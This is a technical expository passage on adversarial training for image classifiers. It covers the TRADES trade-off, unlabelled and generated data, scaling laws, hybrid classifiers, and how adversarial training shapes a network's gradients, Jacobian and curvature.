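Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived the TRADES objective by splitting robust error in two. An attacker gets a wrong answer if the network already misclassifies the image, or if it classifies the image correctly but its decision boundary lies within the perturbation budget. Therefore

robust error = clean error + boundary error

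One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under twenty steps of PGD. Its clean error was 15.08% and its boundary error 28.31%, which add up to a robust error of 43.39%.

These errors are counts of mistakes, and a tiny change to the weights usually leaves a count unchanged, so gradient training can't reduce them directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced each count with a loss that has a useful gradient. With two classes, the network gives one score f(x) whose sign is the predicted class, and the label y is 1 or −1. The argument is easiest to follow with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which is at least 1 whenever z is zero or negative.

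1. The network misclassifies x when f(x) × y is zero or negative. The average hinge loss of this product is therefore at least as large as the clean error.
2. A correctly classified image lies within the budget of the boundary only if some allowed x′ has a score of zero or the opposite sign. Then f(x) × f(x′) is zero or negative, and so is that product divided by any positive number λ. The largest hinge loss of f(x) × f(x′)/λ over all allowed x′, averaged over the images, is therefore at least as large as the boundary error.
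3. The sum of the two losses is an upper bound on robust error, so training that lowers the sum lowers the bound.

If f(x) is 2, λ is 1 and the worst allowed change lowers the score to −0.5, the product is −1 and the second loss is 2. If the score falls only to 0.5, the product is 1 and the second loss is zero. The published theorem, which is sharper than this sketch, bounds the amount by which robust error exceeds the Bayes classifier's clean error. Zhang and colleagues proved that no bound of its kind is tighter for every distribution.

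For more than two classes, TRADES minimises

the average over (x, y) of: L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ near x of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image x. The second measures how much the network's probabilities for x differ from those for the attacked image x′, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weight 1/λ on the second term controls how much robustness counts. Mądry and colleagues' objective has only one term, which compares the network's prediction for the attacked image with the label.

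A weight of zero gives standard training, and a very large weight pushes the classifier towards giving every input the same answer. Zhang and colleagues illustrated these extremes with inputs between 0 and 1 whose class switches every ε. The Bayes classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As the weight grows, the classifier that minimises the objective shifts from the first to the second.

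They also measured the frontier of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under twenty steps of PGD:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it further, to 5, adds only 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy falls by only 0.25 points across the whole range.

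Changing the weight selects a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but it is less clear that TRADES improved the available trade-offs. On a WideResNet-34-10, its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, and its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. But Rice and colleagues matched its robustness with ordinary PGD training by stopping early. Some robustness results for TRADES are also too high. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that certain training settings cause gradient masking in TRADES networks.

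### Unlabelled and generated images

The second term of TRADES contains no label, so it can use unlabelled images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, also gave such images labels, in a method called robust self-training. A standard network first assigns classes to the unlabelled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on both these and the labelled images. With 500,000 unlabelled images from the web added to CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose more than 5 points above the best earlier results.

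The Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues shows why guessed labels can be good enough. In that problem, one labelled example was enough for clean accuracy, while robustness took about twelve. A classifier built from the first example can label the other eleven with few mistakes. Carmon and colleagues proved that with self-training, robustness in this problem needs no more labels than clean accuracy does. On CIFAR-10, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

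Self-training can also recover clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains that the robust network learns to copy a standard network's predictions over much more of the distribution. In Raghunathan and colleagues' staircase example, these predictions would keep the curve near the right height between the original training points, where it had drifted under robust training.

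Image generators later replaced the web collections. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step. Robust accuracy reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, gains of 4.58 and 8.03 points over the previous best results. Larger sets of generated images also raised clean accuracy, so they improved the best available trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A generator's internal features can also help. Huang and colleagues found that these features are already partly robust, and also trained classifiers to match them.

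However, generated images can bring in outside information. Prach and Lampert used a set of one million CIFAR-style images that its creators had filtered with a model trained on 940 million other images. A network trained on such a set indirectly learns from more than the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, even if a leaderboard counts it as using no extra data.

### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more generated images could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million CIFAR-style images. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. One of their formulas for the resulting loss is

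loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. E is the loss that remains at any size, and it is larger for poorer images.

According to the fits, N and D should increase at about the same rate when the images are good. By that standard, Zekai Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, and clean accuracy stayed about the same, at 93.11%. With much more computation, a larger network, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

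The fitted curves also level off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited images as good as real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading processors. Their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations to train.

### Attacked images that people misread

To find out where the ceiling comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the people then classified the originals. The people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

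The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the 727, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

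The match between the two figures near 90% is weaker support for the ceiling than it seems. All three people belonged to the research team, and their 90.46% assumes perfect answers on images they never saw. The attack had targeted the network, so one designed to fool people might lower the figure. The prediction also extends the fitted curve far beyond any network trained so far.

Still, the study gives a first rough estimate that an attack at the usual budget can make about 7% of CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Such images limit robust accuracy, since a good classifier should change its answer when the object changes. They alone needn't lower clean accuracy, because the same classifier can still label the original images correctly.

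### Later results and the forecast

The record has risen by little more than a point since then, with the vision transformer ViT-L/2 reaching 74.97% in 2025. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher figure, but it did not hold up under an adapted attack. The paper's operator replaces any internal feature value close to its average with that average. Small changes to these values therefore don't affect the output, so the gradient through them is zero and an ordinary attack can't use it to choose a direction. This may explain the inflated figure.

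The scaling laws predict such slow progress, but it can't confirm a ceiling 15 points higher. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites the plateau near 90% from the earlier work. The laws also cover only WideResNets. ViT-L/2 was more robust than Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and 2.1 points more accurate on clean images, so a different architecture may follow a better curve.

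### Combining a standard and a robust network

A hybrid classifier takes its clean accuracy from one network and its robustness from another. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, built hybrids from networks that other researchers had already trained. The hybrid's score for each class is

(1 − α) × the standard network's probability + α × the robust network's probability

with α between 0.5 and 1. MixedNUTS first sets the standard network's probability to 1 for its top class and 0 for the others. If the two networks disagree, the robust network's choice wins when its probability, according to the robust network, exceeds that of the standard network's choice by more than (1 − α)/α.

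With α = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. Suppose an attacker has made the standard network classify an image as "horse". If the robust network assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "deer" and 0.20 to "horse", the lead is 0.50 and the hybrid still outputs "deer". If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, the lead is 0.05 and the hybrid outputs "horse".

This helps because robust networks are usually more confident in their correct answers, even under attack, than in their mistakes on unaltered images. The standard network can therefore correct many of those mistakes without determining the answer on attacked images. MixedNUTS increases this difference in confidence by transforming the robust network's logits so that small margins shrink and large ones grow. It uses a search to choose the transformation's three parameters together with α.

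| Images | Robust network: clean / AutoAttack | Standard network: clean / AutoAttack | Hybrid: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 98.50% / 0% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 91.38% / 0% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 86.18% / 0% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

Turning probabilities into zeros and ones removes the gradient, so Bai and colleagues gave the attack a smooth substitute for the hybrid and let the attack partly bypass the logit transformation. Without the bypass, the CIFAR-100 hybrid appeared to have 42.97% robust accuracy, and Square Attack broke 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed. With the bypass, measured robust accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack broke no additional images, so the lower figure is fairly credible.

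Bai and colleagues also compared accuracy-robustness frontiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A hybrid of a standard network and a TRADES network did better than single TRADES networks trained with different weights. A larger TRADES network, equal in size to the hybrid, still did worse than the hybrid, although its training schedule may not have suited it. Mixing therefore improves the frontier in the range between the two component networks, but the hybrids in the table are all slightly less robust than their robust components. The hybrids also benefit from standard networks pretrained on large outside data sets, and they need about 25% more computation per image on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet.

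### Recent training objectives

Other researchers kept a single network and changed what it learns from attacked images. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that four training methods mostly fail on the same images. For more than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, either all four resulting networks withstood the attack or none did. They conclude that requiring the same class for an image and its attacked version is too strict. The shared failures could equally come from a shortage of data, or from images that the attack has made unrecognisable.

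To fix this, it gives every class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. Training assigns an unaltered deer image mainly to "deer" and an attacked one mainly to "dummy deer", with some weight on the other class of the pair. At test time, both outputs count as deer. The shared weight proved essential, since a version without it did very well under PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack.

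In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the training attack on images that the network classified correctly but whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the usual budget. This barely affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, while weakening the attack on other images reduced robustness. Their method therefore uses weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary. It also attacks two augmented copies of each image, blends the results, and trains the network so that its output for the blend matches the same mixture of its outputs for the two unattacked copies. This is meant to make the network's internal response change in step with the input, as long as the predicted class stays the same.

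RPAT (ICCV 2025) similarly encourages the network's response to change smoothly as the perturbation grows. Conflict-aware weighting (BMVC 2025) instead adjusts the balance between the clean and adversarial losses when their gradients conflict. *Robust Alignment* compares its results with RPAT but not with conflict-aware weighting, which is therefore missing below. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and no extra images.

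| Architecture | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18 | Cons-AT, which matches outputs for two attacked copies | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| ResNet-18 | Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD with dummy classes | 88.81% | 58.61% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES with dummy classes | 77.74% | 48.17% |
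| PreActResNet-18 | PGD with averaged weights | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT, an earlier method that also averages weights | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| PreActResNet-18 | RPAT | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Robust Alignment added to ReBAT | 82.76% | 51.65% |

Robust Alignment slightly improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. It beats PGD training by 0.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.2 points in robust accuracy, and ReBAT by 0.7 and 0.9 points. Its lead over Cons-AT on the ResNet-18 is no larger than the variation between runs. RPAT performs almost the same as ReBAT. TRADES gives a different trade-off, with higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy than PGD training.

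The dummy classes seem to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness much more, but their 58.61% may not be comparable with the other results. An attack that treats the 20 outputs as separate classes may only move an image from "deer" to "dummy deer", which doesn't change the final answer. A fair attack has to combine each pair of outputs first. The developers keep this step outside the network's computation and describe that as a further obstacle for attackers, but an attacker who fully knows the defence can include it.

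The robustness claimed for dummy classes is doubtful for other reasons too. It would make a ResNet-18 more robust than the much larger WideResNet-34-10 that Huang and colleagues trained without synthetic images, which reached 57.71% robust accuracy. When the developers combined dummy classes with TRADES, most of the gain in robustness disappeared and clean accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100, adding dummy classes to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 56.56% to 70.71%, but robust accuracy only from 25.02% to 25.20%. An independent test with an attack adapted to the defence could settle the matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* used such a test to reduce another defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

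Even honest differences in how papers test networks can be as large as the gains that recent methods report. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested networks on a quarter of the CIFAR images with a reduced set of attacks, and its scores were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. *Robust Alignment* took many scores for rival methods from earlier papers. For two of those methods, it lists identical CIFAR-100 results in its ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18 comparisons, so at least one comparison probably mixes architectures.

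### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Adversarial training can also start from a network already trained on a large data set. To save memory, several methods freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. The resulting networks tend to be less robust than those in which all the weights are adversarially trained. Zhaoxin Wang and colleagues attribute this to robustness being concentrated in a small share of the weights. In their vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size during adversarial training.

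Setting these weights to zero after training reduced robust accuracy under twenty steps of PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% of weights reduced it only to 39.48%. Zeroing the selected weights also reduced clean accuracy, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the network needs them for ordinary classification too.

Their method runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then returns to the pretrained network and trains only those weights. Compared with LoRA, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.04 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 2.83 points, while training 3.1 million weights instead of 4.7 million. This improves the trade-off between accuracy and robustness among methods that train few weights. It was also more robust than full adversarial training of the same transformer, though on two other architectures it was only nearly as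 robust. It saves memory rather than computation, since each step still computes the gradient for every weight. These scores aren't comparable with those of the ResNet-18s above, which had no ImageNet pretraining.

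## What does adversarial training do to a network's Jacobian?

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on attacked images. Its objective has no Jacobian term, but for small perturbations this loss depends on the network's derivatives at the original image, so lowering it also changes those derivatives.

### A penalty on the input gradient

If an attacker changes an image by a small δ, the loss rises by roughly the dot product of δ and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The largest rise that a budget of ε allows is therefore

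max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of: gradient · δ = ε × dual norm of the gradient

The dual norm depends on which norm limits δ in the threat model. It is the gradient's ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget and its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, for an ℓ∞ budget. Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient is (3, −4) and ε is 0.1. An ℓ∞ attacker raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, which increases the loss by 0.1 × 7, or 0.7. An ℓ2 attacker changes them by 0.06 and −0.08, which increases the loss by 0.1 × 5, or 0.5.

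To first order, the objective of Mądry and colleagues is the ordinary loss plus ε times the dual norm of its gradient. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues derived the same result for an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked images, with a penalty weight of ε/2. FGSM training therefore approximates a penalty on the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Training against ℓ2 attacks approximates double backpropagation, a gradient penalty that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

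Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the approximation by training small CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, single-step attacks and seven-step PGD. At matching strengths, the methods produced nearly the same gradient norms and the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But the test attack could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. A first-order approximation gets less accurate as the perturbation grows, so the methods may not match as closely at 8/255.

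### Why larger images make networks more vulnerable

Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that the effect of an ℓ∞ attack on a linear function grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, if the average weight stays the same. But standard initialisation gives a neural network's weights a typical size proportional to 1/√d, so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. An attack then adds up d effects of size ε/√d, for a total of ε√d.

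Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this growth occurs in a wide class of ReLU networks with random initial weights, almost regardless of their architecture. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. The proof doesn't cover residual networks or any network after training.

To test trained networks, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to up to 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained networks of the same size on each version. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, which is eight times as large at 256 pixels per side as at 32. Networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable, but their clean accuracy was the same.

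The enlarged images are no harder to classify robustly than the small ones. Averaging each block of copied pixels restores the small image with no pixel changed by more than ε, and a robust classifier for small images can then classify the result. The extra vulnerability must therefore come from the networks and their training. PGD training reduced the dependence on image size, and strong enough training nearly removed it.

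The smaller gradients generalized poorly to new images. As training continued, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger images. Robust overfitting follows a similar pattern.

### PGD as a power iteration

The loss gradient combines the responses of all the logits into one vector. Roth and colleagues studied the whole Jacobian by comparing PGD with power iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, then by the matrix's transpose, and rescales the result.

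The two-pixel network from the first section has a Jacobian with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Suppose the algorithm starts with the vector (1, 0), which brightens only pixel 1.

1. Multiplying by the Jacobian gives (2, −1), the change in the two logits.
2. Multiplying by the transpose gives (5, −4), a new direction in pixel space.
3. Another full round gives (41, −40).

The direction quickly approaches (1, −1), because the matrix stretches (1, −1) by a factor of 3 and leaves the length of (1, 1) unchanged. Each round multiplies by both the matrix and its transpose, so the (1, −1) component grows ninefold relative to the (1, 1) component.

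An ℓ2 PGD attack works in much the same way. The forward pass shows how the current perturbation changes the logits, the backward pass multiplies a vector of logit changes by the Jacobian's transpose, and the projection rescales the result to fit the budget. Roth and colleagues proved that the two procedures are identical when the attack maximises the distance between the logits of the original and altered images. The training objective is then

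L(x, y) + λ × max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ = L(x, y) + λε × ‖J‖

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖J‖ is the operator norm of the Jacobian, the largest output that an input change of size 1 can produce. If ℓ2 measures both sizes, the operator norm is the spectral norm, which is 3 in the example. With an ℓ∞ limit on the input, an attacker can change both pixels by 1 in opposite directions. The logits then change by (3, −3), so the norm is 4.24. Computing this mixed norm exactly is NP-hard, so for ℓ∞ attacks the theorem equates two approximate searches, and neither is certain to find the true maximum.

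The proof requires three conditions:

- Every image within the budget lies on the same linear piece of the network, so the Jacobian is constant.
- The attack maximises an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance between logits.
- The attack's step size is unlimited, so each step depends only on the latest gradient and not on the previous position.

Ordinary adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly. The step size seems to matter least. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy first rose with the step size, then stayed level even for very large steps. The linear-piece condition fails because an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, but the theorem can still hold approximately if the Jacobian changes little from one piece to the next.

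The effect on the Jacobian depends more fundamentally on the choice of loss. With cross-entropy, the backward pass starts from p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For small budgets, training therefore penalises the size of the loss gradient, Jᵀ(p − y). When the network classifies an image correctly with near certainty, this penalty is small even if the Jacobian is large, because p − y is close to zero.

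The spectral norm can also include changes that don't affect the prediction. If the Jacobian's rows were (2, 1) and (1, 2), the largest singular value would again be 3, but its input direction would be (1, 1), which raises both logits equally and so changes no prediction. A cross-entropy attack would instead move along (1, −1), which this matrix stretches by only 1. The theorem therefore describes a method similar to the usual one but not identical. TRADES is somewhat closer to the theorem because it also compares two outputs, though as probabilities instead of logits.

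### Singular values and linearity near the data

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network in several ways. Standard training gave 93.5% clean accuracy, and ℓ2 adversarial training gave 83.6%. A penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image gave 84.6%, and a penalty on the weight matrices gave 81.5%.

The researchers computed all the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian for 200 test images and their attacked versions. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both made the singular values much smaller, while the weight penalty barely changed them. These measurements leave out the final layer, which turns the hidden features into logits, so they don't directly measure the logits' sensitivity.

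In every trained network, the attacks aligned most strongly with the Jacobian's leading singular vectors. Larger perturbations aligned less well with the leading vector, as expected if the Jacobian changes along the perturbation. The alignment was stronger in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one.

Roth and colleagues also compared the actual change in the hidden features with the change the Jacobian predicts. In the adversarially trained network, the prediction remained accurate up to about the training budget, even along the attack direction. In the standard network, it became inaccurate at much smaller perturbations, and the Jacobian's largest singular value rose as the input moved away from the image. These results support the theorem as an approximation for robust networks, although they don't remove the difference between the losses.

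Adversarial training enlarged the linear pieces around test images but not around random points in the input space. The network's behaviour far from real images can therefore remain as irregular as before.

Networks trained with the Jacobian penalty were as robust to PGD as adversarially trained ones. This isn't strong evidence that a smaller Jacobian is enough, because the two methods were very similar in practice. The version of the penalty that Roth and colleagues found more stable moves the image a fixed distance along the leading singular vector and penalises the resulting change in the logits. The listed distance, 1.75, equals the budget for adversarial training, so this penalty responds to changes in the Jacobian over that distance as well as to the derivative at the image.

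### Why weight penalties barely change the Jacobian

A weight penalty limits the spectral norm of each layer's matrix. The product of these norms is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at every input, and controlling it takes little compute because it doesn't depend on the images.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies pixel 1 by 10 and pixel 2 by 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave both pixels unchanged, so their combined spectral norm is 1. Training can lower such a bound without reducing the network's sensitivity at any real image.

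A limit applied across the whole input space can also penalise the wrong regions. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier as nearly constant around the images of each class and changing steeply in the empty space between classes. Those steep changes are harmless, but they largely determine the global norm.

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, found another problem in a tiny network with one hidden layer. A penalty on every layer mostly shrank the final one, which reduced the logits but hardly moved the decision boundary. Leaving the final layer out of the penalty moved the boundary further from the data, and it did the same on MNIST. Weight penalties can therefore improve robustness in small networks if they act on the right layers.

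### The margin matters as much as the Jacobian

Dividing every logit by 20 also divides the Jacobian by 20, but it changes no prediction and makes no attack harder. A small Jacobian therefore doesn't prove that a network is robust. What matters is how far the true class leads compared with how quickly an attacker can reduce that lead. To first order, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary with another class is

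distance ≈ (logit of the true class − logit of the other class) / ℓ2 norm of the gradient of that difference

The numerator is called the margin. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, used this formula to derive a lower bound on the distance. The bound is the smallest margin divided by √2 times the Jacobian's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Like the formula, the bound assumes that the gradients stay constant up to the boundary.

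In the two-pixel network, suppose class A is correct and leads by 0.5. The gradient of the lead is (3, −3), with a length of 4.24, so the boundary is 0.118 away. Multiplying both logits by a constant has these effects:

| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Spectral norm of the Jacobian | ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.118 |
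| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.60 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 10 | 60 | 0.004 | 0.118 |

The loss gradient can also be misleading. It becomes small when the logits are very small, because the Jacobian shrinks. It also becomes small when the logits are very large, which is the gradient masking described in the first section.

A network can't lower its total training loss just by shrinking the logits, because cross-entropy rises as the margin shrinks. Training with the penalty therefore favours a larger margin relative to the Jacobian, but part of a measured fall in the Jacobian may come from smaller margins. On MNIST, Jakubovitz and Giryes' penalty reduced the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4. The average perturbation needed to fool the network, as a share of the image's norm, rose only from 20.7% to 34.2%, a factor of about 1.7. Smaller margins probably explain much of the gap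 between these two factors, although changes in the Jacobian between the image and the decision boundary may also contribute.

### Penalising gradients instead of attacking

If adversarial training works by reducing gradients, a direct penalty on gradients should give similar robustness without an attack. Early results depended heavily on how robustness was tested. Jakubovitz and Giryes added their Frobenius penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average perturbation needed to fool the network from 1.2% to 3.4% of the image's length, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 88.79% to 89.16%. But they tested only FGSM and two other attacks, not PGD.

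Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tested double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*. Accuracy was 28.3% under FGSM but zero under ten steps of PGD. Clean accuracy was 95.7%, slightly above the standard network's 95.0%, so the penalty may have been too weak to change the network much.

The most convincing result for gradient penalties came later, on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient at unaltered images. They tested Swin-B, a vision transformer, and ResNet-50 with either ReLUs or GELUs (a smooth alternative), using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

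| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Standard | 84.19% | 0% |
| Swin-B | Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Swin-B | PGD, three steps | 77.20% | 56.12% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLUs | Gradient penalty | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLUs | PGD, three steps | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| ResNet-50 with GELUs | Gradient penalty | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| ResNet-50 with GELUs | PGD, three steps | 59.34% | 32.64% |

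On Swin-B, the penalty achieved 92% of PGD training's robust accuracy and took 63% as long per batch. The two methods were closer at smaller budgets, with robust accuracies of 66.20% and 67.38% at 2/255. Increasing the penalty's weight raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The result for ReLUs may explain why earlier gradient penalties did so poorly. Reducing the penalty requires calculating how a change in the weights would change the input gradient. This calculation leaves out the jump in a ReLU's slope from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, so a weight update can fail to reduce the penalty as predicted. Smooth units avoid this problem. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training collapsed with a high initial learning rate or without an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

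Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the Swin-B result. Doubling the iterations for most of the attack's components lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Adversarial images generated on a PGD-trained network were less effective against the Swin-B than direct attacks, and accuracy fell towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the researchers reported 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy with the penalty, and 69.81% and 42.05% with PGD training. Their PGD baseline was weak, which makes the penalty's higher clean accuracy less impressive. In the comparison of training objectives above, the same kind of network did much better on both measures with PGD training and averaged weights.

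In publicly available ImageNet networks, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was 3,892 for a standard Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one. Within the adversarially trained network, the norm averaged 11 for images on which a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 for those on which it succeeded. Some of the gap between these two groups of images may reflect confidence, since the loss gradient is also larger when the network is less sure of the true class.

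### Curvature

The gradient gives only the slope at the original image. If the slope increases along the attack's path, the loss rises faster than the first-order formula predicts. The next term in the approximation is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Suppose the slope is 1 and the second derivative is 100 along the attack direction. A step of 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.1 from the slope and another 0.5 from the curvature.

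Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured both on ImageNet. These averages vary enormously between images, particularly for the standard network.

| Training of Swin-B | ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient | Spectral norm of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| PGD, three steps | 0.31 | 0.75 |

The two robust networks are almost identical at the original images, even though one is 4.5 points more robust, but they differ along the path of an attack. The gradient-penalty network's curvature rose sharply just beyond the original image, and its loss and gradient then grew faster than those of the PGD-trained network. PGD training penalises this behaviour directly because it evaluates the loss at distant points within the budget.

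Curvature also helps explain why FGSM training can fail even though it is equivalent to a gradient penalty to first order. FGSM training measures the loss at one distant point, and a network can lower the loss there by bending its output between the image and that point, without becoming robust to smaller changes along the way. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B with FGSM, it was nearly as robust as the network with the gradient penalty until epoch 43. Its robustness then collapsed, while that of the other network didn't. At epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy was 52% under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. In Chan and colleagues' plots, the loss around images was jagged for a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM and much smoother for one trained with PGD.

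Some researchers have therefore penalised curvature itself. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a curvature penalty in 2018, and in 2019 Chongli Qin and colleagues penalised the difference between the actual loss at an adversarial image and its linear estimate. Low curvature alone doesn't make a classifier robust. A linear classifier, such as the example with 3,072 weights in the first section, has no curvature in its logits and can still be extremely vulnerable. A curvature penalty makes the gradient a better guide to what happens within the budget, but robustness also requires the gradient to be small relative to the margin.

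### Why robust gradients resemble the image

A standard network's loss gradient usually looks like noise when displayed as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues observed that an adversarially trained network's gradient loosely resembles the input image, with the largest values around the outline of the object.

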